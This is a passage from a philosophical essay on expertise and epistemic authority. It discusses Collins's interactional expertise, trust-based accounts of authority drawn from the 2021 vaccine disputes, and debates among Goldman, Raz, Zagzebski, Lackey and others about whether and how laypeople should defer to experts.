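This seems sensible advice for a sociologist studying an unresolved dispute, but a rule for explaining beliefs does not show that truth is irrelevant to whose beliefs deserve acceptance. A patient who asks whether a drug works wants to know its real effect, not why cardiologists believe it works, even if she can learn about that effect only through them.

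A definition of expertise that leaves out truth also needs another way to exclude trivial skills. Collins says that wearing brown shoes isn't an expertise because nobody has to join a group to learn it. His test is the Imitation Game, in which an expert judge questions a real expert and someone pretending to be one, then compares their answers. It adapts Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence by replacing the machine with a person. If anyone could pass without having spent time in the group, there is no expertise to detect. An expertise doesn't have to be rare. Speaking English is a specialist skill in France but what Collins calls a ubiquitous expertise in England.

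### Collins among the physicists

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language gained without doing the work. Collins developed the second idea partly from a dispute about whether computers could have human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a machine would need a human-like body. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat replied that people born with severe physical disabilities would then lack human intelligence too, although no test of conversation could tell them from anyone else. Collins largely sides with Lenat. He argues that such people learn to speak well about activities they have never performed, as does a sociologist who spends years with a group of specialists.

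Since 1972, the sociologist Collins had been studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time from violent events such as the collision of black holes. He took part in two tests of his fluency in their field, and *Nature* reported the first in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set technical questions for Collins and another physicist in the field, who both answered quickly and without technical sources. A panel of other gravitational-wave physicists then tried to guess which answers were the sociologist's. According to Collins, he did better than the physicist.

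In the second test, Collins answered the same questions as a small panel of gravitational-wave physicists, a panel of physicists from other fields, and a panel of non-physicists. Specialists marked the answers instead of guessing who had written them. Collins scored nearly as well as the gravitational-wave physicists and clearly better than the other two panels.

The second test is more informative. In the first, Collins had a single opponent, who may have written carelessly, and a guess about authorship can depend on style as much as content. The comparison panels in the second make it unlikely that general scientific knowledge or a confident manner was enough, since the other physicists presumably had plenty of scientific knowledge. Still, both tests concern one man with decades of exposure to one field. He ranks the results in the 2018 article without giving the scores, so the size of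 the gaps is unclear.

Unusually, the judges approved answers without knowing who had written them, so Collins could not benefit from a title or a reputation. A charlatan with nothing but a good bedside manner would presumably fail such a test. The physicists' verdict therefore looks more like an examiner's mark than a vote, because it was evidence of an ability that Collins already had.

People could disagree about what the ability was. Collins thinks that fluent talk requires practical judgement. He expects to make the same judgements as the physicists because he has spent so long among them, but he doesn't claim that he could do their work. He says that someone who has listened to cyclists for years could say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle and still fall off. By analogy, passing shows that a person who does no physics can answer questions that words can settle as physicists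 would, but not that he could align a detector or notice from the look of a signal that equipment was failing.

Interactional expertise may be enough for some jobs. Collins gives the example of technical managers, who don't work on the apparatus but have to make decisions that will convince scientists. Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, a large American gravitational-wave observatory, agreed that interactional expertise was central to his role. Peer reviewers also judge work they could not do themselves, and Collins told Physics World that "there would be no science without interactional expertise". However, Sanders and his superior Barry Barish were physicists with laboratory experience of their own, which makes the managers weaker evidence. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* classifies this separately as referred expertise, meaning hands-on experience in one field applied indirectly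 in another, and gives the example of a physicist who runs a telescope project. Collins's own tests avoid this problem because he had never practised physics.

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, had objected to the category before the tests. They argued that it gives activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators the same standing as knowers, and that Collins misunderstands the body's role in knowledge. The tests partly answer the first objection, because they can show which journalists and activists are fluent. They don't address the second, since every question and answer was in words.

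A layperson could sensibly ask Collins what gravitational-wave physicists think, and he would probably report their views correctly. But he learned his judgements from them, so where the whole field was mistaken he would probably be mistaken too, and the judges would still mark his answers as correct.

### The public that lives with the advice

In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy children aged 12 to 15. It cited evidence linking some of the vaccines to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and judged the margin of benefit too small. A few days later the British government authorised vaccination anyway, having also considered disruption to schools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States was recommending vaccination for the same age group at the time.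 Parents had to decide which of two groups of specialists with similar credentials to believe.

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, argue that nobody can be an expert on matters affecting the public's interests without being trusted as one. They define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. Such authority, they say, often depends on whether an audience perceives the experts as accurate, and being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The public's trust is therefore part of what makes someone an authority, but only in fields that affect the public.

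Giubilini and colleagues argue against defining expertise by truth because doing so presupposes a standpoint from which the truth is already known. People may be unable to reach that standpoint, and laypeople who did reach it would no longer need experts. Goldman's reply about facts that are hard to discover applies here too. Giubilini and colleagues could answer that a notion of expertise is of little use if nobody can apply it when it matters. That demand is fair, but trust doesn't meet it in their own case, where the parents' problem was not knowing whom to trust.

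Their second argument is that experts must have knowledge that serves the needs and interests of some audience, so recognition by fellow specialists cannot be sufficient for expertise. It would be odd, they say, to call someone an expert on what he had for breakfast, or to claim expertise in alchemy today, because society has no use for either. Even if this is correct, it shows only that the public must have a stake in a subject, and people can have a stake in what they distrust. A town that refuses every vaccine, for example, has as much reason as any other to care whether vaccines work.

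Later in the paper, their description of experts with authority changes from those whom people do trust to those whom people have "sufficiently strong reasons to trust". Suppose that a forged document persuades a town that its honest and capable vaccine specialist takes bribes. She has lost her authority under the earlier definition, but may have kept it under the later one, at least among people who have seen her good record and could easily find out about the forgery. Even Cassandra might count as an authority under the later definition, if enough Trojans had watched her earlier prophecies come true.

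The journal *Diametros* published the paper in a 2025 issue with a reply by the philosopher Jamie Watson, *Expert Authority and Objectivity*. Watson (2025) first argues that if being an expert requires being trusted, no one can distrust an expert. Giubilini and colleagues call a lack of trust in public health experts "particularly serious". But taken literally, their view implies that a health official whom the public distrusts is not an expert, so the public has only failed to trust another non-expert, and nothing serious has happened.

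Giubilini and colleagues could reply by comparing authority to elected office. A candidate who lacks the votes doesn't become a member of parliament, and someone can regret this because she would have been a good one. Similarly, a person who knows a great deal about vaccines could lack the trust that would make her an authority. This makes the claim coherent, but to explain why the public's distrust is regrettable, Giubilini and colleagues have to point to her knowledge and honesty, which she has before anyone trusts her. Those qualities then explain why people ought to believe her, and she needs trust only for her advice to have an effect.

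Watson also asks how many people must trust someone to make her an expert. If large parts of a population trust creationists and Darwinists equally, are both authoritative even though they contradict each other? It is perhaps unfair to demand a number, since authority on the earlier definition is a matter of degree, and nobody can say how many speakers it takes to give a word a new meaning either. Authorities can also disagree, as vaccine specialists did in 2021. But it is hard to accept that each new convert to creationism would give its advocates more authority about the history of life.

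Watson also distinguishes having authority from exercising it. He rejects the argument that experts whom nobody trusts cannot exercise authority and therefore do not have it, because it treats epistemic authority like political power. A ruler whom nobody obeys has arguably stopped ruling, but Cassandra, he says, "was no less correct for not being believed". If one person has a clear view of a road and another has a poor one, the first is in a better position to say what is on it, even if the second refuses to listen. The first person can exercise her authority simply by reporting what she sees.

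That last remark would not persuade a convinced acceptance theorist, who denies only that being correct gave her any standing in relation to the Trojans. Watson answers that such standing concerns what people should believe. Once people have seen evidence that someone is reliable, they would be irresponsible not to trust her. So he gives the audience some part, but he holds that the evidence obliges them to believe.

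Watson also considers a more charitable reading of Giubilini and colleagues, on which expertise is objective and authority depends on whether the public sees reasons to trust the experts. He rejects this too, because he thinks public approval does not change what the public ought to believe. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on bad air were experts in their day. On this reading, if modern readers found their books humbler and more honest than those of the scientists who blamed microbes, and the two groups were otherwise equal, the bad-air theory would become authoritative. Giubilini and colleagues could answer that the groups are not equal, since medicine based on the germ theory has worked, but that answer relies on the theory's success rather than on public trust.

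Watson accepts that trust is necessary within a field, because no scientist can check everything her work depends on. He quotes the sociologist Gil Eyal, who describes scientists' reliance on one another as "virtual witnessing", a phrase familiar from accounts of Boyle. In Watson's view, long study, independent review and criticism by peers give a consensus its authority before it reaches the public. This makes fellow specialists, rather than the public, the qualified audience. But Watson is not an acceptance theorist, because he treats the specialists' agreement as evidence of the best available judgement.

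Giubilini and colleagues usefully advise experts to admit uncertainty, disclose disagreement, and say which parts of a recommendation rest on values, such as how much risk to a child is tolerable. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts the emphasis from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. None of this requires authority to consist in trust. Watson imagines that in 2021 the American officials had been fully candid and the British committee evasive. He thinks parents should still have suspended judgement about the vaccine's safety, because greater candour on one side would not have changed what either side knew about myocarditis.

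### Astrologers and sects

Astrologers and sects have audiences that accept them. If acceptance makes authority deserved, a sect's theologians deserve to be believed by the sect. An acceptance theorist can reply that the sect isn't a qualified audience, but then has to explain what disqualifies it. The explanation can't be small size or lack of training, because astrology has a large following, and astrologers undergo long training and can tell a colleague from an impostor. If the theorist says that the stars do not influence people's careers, he is appealing to the truth about the subject, which acceptance was supposed to make unnecessary.

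Giubilini and colleagues try to exclude alchemy by saying it has no current relevance to society. That may work for alchemy, but it works less well for astrology, because many people consult astrologers about marriage and money. The relevance requirement does not exclude a subject that people care about, even if its specialists know nothing.

Collins instead accepts the conclusion. He holds that astrologers are experts in astrology and alchemists were experts in alchemy, because they learned the language and practices of a group. An astrologer could pass an Imitation Game judged by other astrologers, while a newspaper columnist who made up her horoscopes would probably fail. Collins says that astronomy, unlike astrology, is generally believed today to be right and effective. He sees an advantage in being able to study the members of a disputed field, such as economists who forecast unemployment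 with statistical models, without first deciding whether their forecasts are any good.

This reply is consistent, and it matches the way people talk about astrologers. But it means that being an expert, in Collins's sense, no longer gives anyone else a reason to believe what the expert says about the world. A woman who learns that her astrologer is a real expert learns that he will read her chart as other astrologers would, but nothing about whether she should marry in June. Collins explains membership and fluency well, but he doesn't explain epistemic authority unless he adds a reason for taking some groups' word over others'.

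He does suggest that such a reason might come from a ubiquitous meta-expertise, which he thinks most citizens have. This is a common understanding of which kinds of expert should carry weight in which decisions. If this understanding is only what most people happen to think, astrology would gain authority whenever enough of them believed in it. If it is an ability to judge well, there must be something that citizens get right or wrong when they use it.

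Collins seems to allow for such mistakes when he discusses the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that reached the end of its life in 1995. In a passage that Watson quotes, he recalls that sinking it had seemed the best option, but environmental groups opposed this, with support from some academics. Shell gave in and cut it up on land. A later analysis, which all the parties accepted, found that disposal at sea would have been among the least environmentally harmful options. Although the campaigners won in 1995, Collins counts their advice as mistaken because of how each method of disposal would have affected the environment.

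## Accounts that rest authority on competence

Collins was judging the Brent Spar campaigners' advice by its results when he called it mistaken. Competence accounts judge advisers in a similar way, so their defenders have to say how much better than a layperson an adviser must be, and on which questions. They also have to explain why one person's greater competence should change what another person believes.

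### Goldman's definition of an expert

Goldman's 2016 definition requires an expert to have both more true beliefs about a field and fewer false ones than most people. A gullible man who believes every medical story he hears could meet the first condition, because he may pick up more truths than his cautious neighbours, along with far more falsehoods. Someone with no opinions about medicine would meet the second, because he would have no false beliefs about it.

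Requiring an expert to have both more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people could exclude real experts. Grundmann points out that an expert forms so many beliefs about her field that she may have more false ones than people who never think about it. Goldman suggests in a footnote that a high ratio of true to false beliefs might be enough. But a ratio alone favours someone who holds only three opinions about medicine and happens to be right about all of them. An expert must therefore usually be right and have answers to many questions.

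The second clause sets a threshold. Goldman imagines an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and knows only three truths about it. That is more than anyone else knows, but he doubts it makes her an expert on the planet. Grundmann has another reason for a threshold. Where most people are very unreliable on a subject, someone slightly better may still be wrong more often than right, and nobody should defer to them. Goldman doesn't say how high the threshold should be, because he thinks the definition of a vague word should also be vague. He also concedes that some truths are more important than others and that he has no easy way to say which. Memorising the serial number of every scanner in a hospital, for example, does little to make someone a radiologist.

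Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on whom they are compared with. Goldman thinks the best physician of the eighth century was an expert for his period, although he held more false medical beliefs than an average physician does now. Grundmann also counts Ptolemy as an expert astronomer in his own time. But he thinks Franz Gall, who judged people's characters from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert, because nobody can judge character competently that way. Being ahead of one's contemporaries is therefore not enough, and the eighth-century physician might not have been an expert either if his treatments harmed as many patients as they helped.

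Goldman's 2001 definition also required the ability to answer new questions. Grundmann gives the example of Jane, who lacks this ability. She believes whatever she reads in a reliable textbook but cannot reach any true conclusion in the field by her own reasoning. She could tell a patient what she had read about a common illness, but she could not help with a combination of symptoms that the book doesn't cover.

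In 2016 Goldman also proposed defining an expert as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems in a field that they could not solve on their own. Grundmann objects that some experts cannot teach, and that someone largely incompetent in a field may still help others with a few truths. Goldman grants in a note that teaching is a separate skill. The definition seems better suited to advisers than to experts in general. A pathologist who cannot make herself understood is still an expert on tumours, but a patient would need someone else as an adviser.

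### Raz's thesis and its transfer to belief

A definition of expertise doesn't explain why anyone should defer to an expert. The most influential explanation comes from a theory of practical authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons he already has by accepting that person's directives as binding than by working out for himself what those reasons require.

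Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the thesis with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members already have reasons to want the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that requires. Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to cases where getting the right result matters more than deciding for oneself. The ban meets this condition because most members would rather have a safe marina than make their own rules about water toys. Choosing a spouse often does not, since many people would rather choose their own even if a matchmaker would choose better. When both conditions hold, the board's rule replaces the reasons the board was supposed to consider. Raz compares this to a court's judgment, after which the parties may not argue the same case again.

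In 2012 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted the thesis to belief. She holds that another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out myself. Judging conscientiously means using my faculties as well as I can to get the truth. An alternative version replaces reaching the truth with forming beliefs that would survive my own reflection. Her test therefore depends on the layperson's judgement, whereas Raz's depends on whether the person would in fact do better by following the authority.

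Zagzebski also adopts preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives the layperson a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces her other reasons rather than being weighed with them. She doesn't have to forget those other reasons. Zagzebski compares her to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these against each other before braking.

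### What overriding an expert costs

Suppose an expert answers 90 per cent of yes/no questions in her field correctly, and a layperson answers 60 per cent correctly. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the layperson does no better or worse on the questions the expert gets wrong. On average, 100 questions would divide as follows.

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
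| Expert right | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Expert wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The expert and the layperson disagree on 42 questions, and the expert is right on 36 of those. A layperson who always adopts the expert's answer gets 90 right. If she follows her own opinion in a random quarter of the disagreements, she loses 9 correct answers and gains 1.5 on average, so her accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent. If she overrides the expert every time they disagree, she is back to 60.

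Raz gives the same argument without numbers. Someone who gives an authority's opinion extra weight, but sometimes still prefers his own, makes as few mistakes as the authority where he follows her and more where he doesn't. Raz concludes that only preemption will bring him up to her level. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will be red or green. If it is green 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about 75 per cent of the time, so if their choices are unrelated to the sequence, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time. The arithmetic does not depend on the authority being human, so it would apply equally to a machine with the same record.

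Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, denies that any of this supports preemption. A layperson could keep all her own reasons, treat the expert's opinion as strong enough to outweigh them every time, and still get 90 answers right. In the example, weighing the two opinions correctly would lead her to side with the expert every time, because the expert is right in six disagreements out of seven. Her score would fall if she gave her own opinion too much weight.

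Weighing also gives the layperson more accurate confidence. She and the expert agree on 58 questions and are right on 54 of them, or about 93 per cent. Someone who replaces all her reasons with the expert's opinion will be 90 per cent confident in it whether or not the expert agreed with her, while someone who weighs both will be 93 per cent confident when they agree and 86 per cent when they disagree. If an operation is worth the risk only when the diagnosis is at least 88 per cent likely to be right, the patient's choice could depend on this difference. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's belief supports a conclusion better when combined with an independent reason.

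Preemptionists reply that experts have usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so weighing them again counts them twice. If a doctor has correctly taken a patient's cough into account and says that pneumonia is 90 per cent likely, the patient shouldn't raise the figure because of the cough. The reply works less well if the doctor says only that it is pneumonia, because the cough may still show how strong the case is. Sometimes, too, the expert has not considered the layperson's reasons. Jäger recounts how the philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully calculated that he should fly a certain leg at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him without knowing whether the instructor had thought about the reasons for flying higher.

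Lackey also thinks that some policies would do better than always deferring, such as following the authority except when one is certain that the authority is wrong. In the example, if the layperson overrode the expert in four disagreements and was right in three of them, her score would rise from 90 to 92. But she is right in only one disagreement in seven overall, and overriding the expert when she feels certain will raise her score only if she is right in more than half of those cases.

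Laypeople can sometimes pick out the exceptions. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, someone who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing has good evidence that the prediction was wrong. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that an expert has no authority on a question that a layperson can settle with an equally good method. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose her authority on the question if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. The example suggests that preemption is at best a rule for questions that laypeople have no good way of checking.

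### Absurd pronouncements

Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Under preemption, his word replaces all her other reasons, so she should believe him despite everything she knows about women. Zagzebski discusses a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski allows that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because the patient trusts her belief about the pills more than her belief in the physician. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd to the patient only because of what else she knows about pills. Comparing the advice with that knowledge looks like the weighing that preemption forbids.

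Grundmann answers in *Preemptive Authority* that outrageousness is not in itself a reason to reject an expert's judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true. A physicist who says that a clock runs faster on a mountain than at sea level may sound as confused as the physician, but she is right. Laypeople therefore need a way to tell true outrageous judgements from false ones without judging the physics or the medicine for themselves. According to Jäger, Grundmann allows them to use evidence from outside the expert's field. They can ask whether other authorities disagree, whether the expert has made a logical mistake, and whether her claim has false implications for another subject. They can easily reject the physician's judgement, since nobody can swallow 4,000 pills an hour, which is more than one a second. Other physicists would support the claim about the clock.

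This is a good reply for patients who can get a second opinion. But Lackey also worries about people who grew up among white supremacists or in a cult. They may judge, as conscientiously as they can, that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, because everything they use to judge the leaders came from the leaders. Jäger points out that the logical mistakes and dissenting authorities Grundmann relies on may not be available to them. Jäger's own solution is to require that an authority really be in a better position to know. The cult's leaders then have no authority, however sincerely their followers believe in them. Jäger admits that this doesn't help the followers find out that their leaders lack authority.

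### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that people should always treat experts as advisers and never as authorities in Zagzebski's sense. An adviser's testimony is evidence for the layperson to weigh alongside other evidence. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors often hear opposing experts and have to evaluate all the evidence, and they would be largely unnecessary if an expert's word replaced their own reasons. Hobbes's counsellors, who supply arguments for the ruler to consider, are advisers of this kind.

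An adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, Matilda, an oncologist, is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague examines them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives the patient the diagnosis as her own assertion. Lackey grants that she knows it is true but thinks she shouldn't assert it in this way, because she couldn't explain it if he asked. The authority model, by contrast, would allow her to answer "because I said so".

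Lackey thinks her model also helps people choose between experts who disagree. A layperson who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable may still see which is better at explaining the issues, listening and taking objections seriously. These are good qualities in a hospital ethics consultant, whose patients may ignore correct advice if they feel bullied. But they are weak evidence of reliability, and a charlatan who talks like a doctor may have most of them. Lackey does say that someone wholly unreliable is not an expert, however well he explains things, but the patient still needs some way to tell whether the explanation is any good.

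Arnon Keren defends preemption by arguing that a speaker who tells a hearer something invites her trust, and that trusting means lowering one's guard. A hearer who keeps checking the claim against her own reasons has kept her guard up. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can lower their guard without dropping it completely. He adds that Keren has not shown when it is rational to trust in this way.

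Jäger's own argument concerns understanding, which he describes as grasping how the parts of a subject are connected. When a student has reasons for thinking that a theorem is false, his geometry teacher wants him to see which of them is mistaken, and he has to use them to find out. She doesn't want him to discard them and simply accept that the theorem is true. Jäger calls someone who helps others in this way a Socratic authority, after the Socrates of Plato's dialogues, who claims no knowledge of the answer but can show people how their beliefs fit together. A preemptionist could reply that the student may let the teacher settle what he believes and still study his old reasons to understand the proof. This seems possible, since Zagzebski does not ask anyone to forget their reasons. But it means that preemption covers only part of what people want from experts. A patient with a burst appendix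 mainly needs the right diagnosis, while one choosing between two long treatments may need to understand how they would affect her life.

### Experts who depend on one another

In *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, Hicks (2023) objects to how competence theorists describe the need for experts. Grundmann's example of superior competence is Sherlock Holmes, who draws better conclusions than Watson from the same evidence. Hicks thinks this example encourages readers to rank people by general intelligence, although he accepts that it does not logically commit anyone to such a ranking. Like Hardwig, he thinks people need experts because there is too much for one person to learn, which makes experts dependent on others too. He estimates that reading all of Wikipedia would take about 143 years of full-time work.

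Competence theorists have a partial answer, because they treat authority as specific to a subject. During the AIDS crisis, virologists knew more than most patients about the virus, but patients often knew more about living with the disease. Each group could be an authority for the other on a different question, and neither ranked higher overall.

It is harder to say whose competence counts when experts combine their work. An oncologist may depend on a radiologist to read a scan and a pathologist to examine a tissue sample, without being able to check their work. Grundmann's rule against borrowing all of one's expertise from a friend doesn't exclude the oncologist, because she does some of the reasoning herself. But much of her accuracy comes from her colleagues. Jäger quotes Neil Levy's suggestion that authorities consist partly in "a distributed network of agents". A competence theorist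 can accept this by comparing the whole team's diagnoses with the patient's guesses. Ranking individual doctors could be misleading, though, since a good oncologist might do badly after moving to a hospital with a poor laboratory.

Hicks also argues that competence is not enough for trustworthiness. In his view, the public health authorities during the AIDS crisis were competent but did not respond to the concerns of ACT-UP, a group of activists who taught themselves a good deal of the science. Officials could be right about every question they chose to study while neglecting those that mattered most to patients. Their answers to the questions they did study would still have been worth believing. One of Jäger's definitions partly addresses this problem, because it requires an authority to be prepared, as well as able, to help the other person achieve her goals.

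### Fields without an answer key

Goldman's definition depends on counting true beliefs, which is easiest where someone can check the answers. Historians may never find out who ordered a medieval murder, but there is a fact about who did, so Goldman's reply that facts can be elusive applies. It is less clear what to count when wine critics disagree about which of two wines is finer, because there may be no fact about which one is.

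Morality is the most disputed case. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath, who argues that experts are easiest to identify where there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that there is no such check for moral expertise. If two philosophers disagree about abortion, nobody can check their answers without taking a side. McGrath's argument shows that a competence account may be true of a field and still not help anyone identify the experts. It doesn't show that there are no moral truths or that nobody is better than others at finding them.

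Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, such as whether abortion is wrong, from secondary questions about the evidence and arguments. Someone could know every important argument about abortion, and how philosophers have replied, without knowing which side is right. Others can check whether a hospital ethics consultant knows the arguments, so she can demonstrate competence in them, but that competence doesn't entitle her to settle the primary question for a patient.

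Experts can also be defined by their evidence. Goldman considers defining an expert as someone who has more or better evidence than most people, which avoids any mention of truth. He worries that different communities may have different standards of evidence. An astrologer has a great deal of evidence about people's futures, but only if birth charts count as evidence. Grundmann prefers an evidence-based definition but requires that the expert's reasoning be more reliable than most people's and that she be sufficiently competent as a result. Reliable reasoning tends to reach true conclusions, so his definition still depends on truth. It excludes the astrologer, but it cannot identify experts on a question that has no true answer.

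### Competence that nobody can detect

Watson imagines a neighbour who makes casual remarks about medicine at a barbecue. She is a physician, but the other guests have no reason to know it. Watson thinks her remarks are still authoritative, and that the guests are not to blame for failing to notice. They would learn more truths by believing her than by believing the equally confident man beside her. But advice to believe the physician is useless to guests who can't tell which of the two is the physician.

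This raises no difficulty for Goldman about who is an expert, but it does raise one about authority if authority gives other people reason to believe. Raz faced a parallel problem about practical authority and, like Viehoff, made authority depend on whether people can recognise it. Placani explains that, under Raz's condition, the people subject to an authority must be able to find out by reasonable inquiry that the authority meets the other conditions. The physician at the barbecue would probably pass the equivalent test for belief, because a guest could ask what she does for a living. A physician who had destroyed every trace of her training and refused to talk about it would not pass.

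Placani doubts that people can satisfy Raz's condition. She argues that people who learn that they would do better by following someone's directives have a reason to act as if that person were a legitimate authority, but not necessarily a reason to believe that the person is one. This is not a serious problem for competence accounts of belief, because learning that a doctor's diagnoses are right nine times out of ten is evidence that her latest diagnosis is true, and so a reason to believe it. Placani also worries that what counts as doing better may be too vague, and this worry is more troublesome in fields such as ethics.

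An accessibility condition can be too weak or too strong. Zagzebski requires only that the layperson judge conscientiously that the other person is a better guide, and a cult member can judge a cult leader that way. Jäger's preferred definition rules out the cult leader by requiring both real superiority and recognition of it, but it also lets a town deprive a seismologist of her authority by refusing to look at her record. Requiring that people be able to recognize the superiority, even if they don't, avoids both results. The cult's leaders have no competence to discover, and the seismologist keeps her authority because the town could have checked her record.

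A competence account with this condition still differs from an acceptance account, because the audience's approval adds nothing to what an inquiry would find. Cassandra is a borderline case. Even if the Trojans had seen her earlier prophecies come true, Apollo's curse would have stopped them from believing the next one. She would have had authority if authority requires only that the evidence was available, but not if the Trojans also had to be able to respond to it.

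Keren's *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that an expert's authority on a particular question depends on whether her belief about that question is well founded. A cardiologist who guesses at a dose is still an expert in cardiology, but she has no authority on the dose. Keren also sees a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. A patient who checks a diagnosis against what she knows about her symptoms is using reasons that preemption requires her to set aside. She could avoid this by checking the doctor instead of the diagnosis, for instance using some of Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts, which include their track records and what other experts think of them.

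## What a layperson can infer from agreement and reputation

A patient can judge whether her doctor is good instead of judging whether her cough means pneumonia, but she may need medical knowledge for that too. If she lacks it, she will probably rely on what other people think of him. How much she can learn from that depends on who they are and how they formed their opinions.

### Can a patient recognise a doctor?

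Plato's *Charmides*, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation, contains an argument that only a doctor can recognise a doctor. Critias, who is discussing temperance with Socrates, defines it as a "science of science", which would tell people what they and others know and don't know. Socrates agrees that such a science sounds valuable, because people who had it would do only what they understood and leave the rest to those who knew, so cities would run without error. He then asks how someone with this science but no knowledge of medicine would examine a doctor. Medicine deals with health and disease, so the examiner would have to find out whether what the doctor says about sick people is true and whether he treats them rightly. Only another doctor could do that. Socrates concludes that people can recognise only practitioners of their own craft.

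He assumes that examining a doctor means checking the doctor's judgements as another doctor would, but a patient can sometimes judge the result. A man whose dislocated shoulder has been put back in place doesn't need medical knowledge to notice that he can lift his arm. Many illnesses pass without treatment, though, so a charlatan will have grateful patients too. To tell his cures from natural recoveries, they would have to know how quickly people recover without treatment.

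Hardwig thinks a patient might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion of incompetence. If doctors can recognise one another's competence, she can ask other physicians about her doctor. She then has good reasons to believe that they have good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for his diagnosis. Hardwig thinks this extends and refines her dependence on experts but doesn't end it.

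Hardwig also denies that a patient's reasons for believing her doctor are evidence for the diagnosis. He argues that learning her doctor has seen an X-ray doesn't strengthen the case for pneumonia, and that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the medical evidence. This seems too strict, since a diagnosis from a doctor who is usually right is itself evidence. But he is right that passing a claim along a chain adds no medical evidence to it.

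### What the layperson must already know

Hardwig later called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a layperson can have grounds for believing that one expert has better reasons than another, even if she cannot follow either expert's reasoning. He imagines her hearing two experts disagree, and lists five sources of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. She needs some prior knowledge to use any of these.

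The experts' arguments help a layperson least if she tries to judge them directly, because many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. She can still watch the debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, she may infer that the first knows more. But she has to be able to tell an answer from a remark that only sounds like one. Goldman warns that a coached witness may seem well informed, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a high price for a good one, as they do in court. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

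Credentials are one kind of appraisal. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. A layperson who relies on a degree therefore needs some reason to think that the examiners' methods work, since astrologers also undergo long training. Goldman also cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

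An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson who reads a company's favourable report should therefore be cautious. But the gap is not an exact measure of bias, since companies may have sponsored research on drugs they already expected to do well. Interests are harder to allow for when a whole field shares them. If researchers exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, their colleagues may have the same motive to let the exaggeration pass.

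Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things probably has some special knowledge, especially if each question had thousands of possible answers. Someone who picks the one drug that works from a whole pharmacy is less likely to have guessed than someone who correctly answers a yes-or-no question.

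But the layperson must be able to find the record and interpret it. A juror cannot look up how often each witness has been right. Levy points out that a driver whose new brakes work knows that the mechanic can fit brakes, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also dispute what the record shows. COVID-19 lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the disease, but they also slowed the economy, and researchers disagree about how recessions affect the number of deaths. According to one study that Levy cites, the recession that began in 2008 led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another found that deaths from all causes tend to fall during recessions.

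### When numbers count

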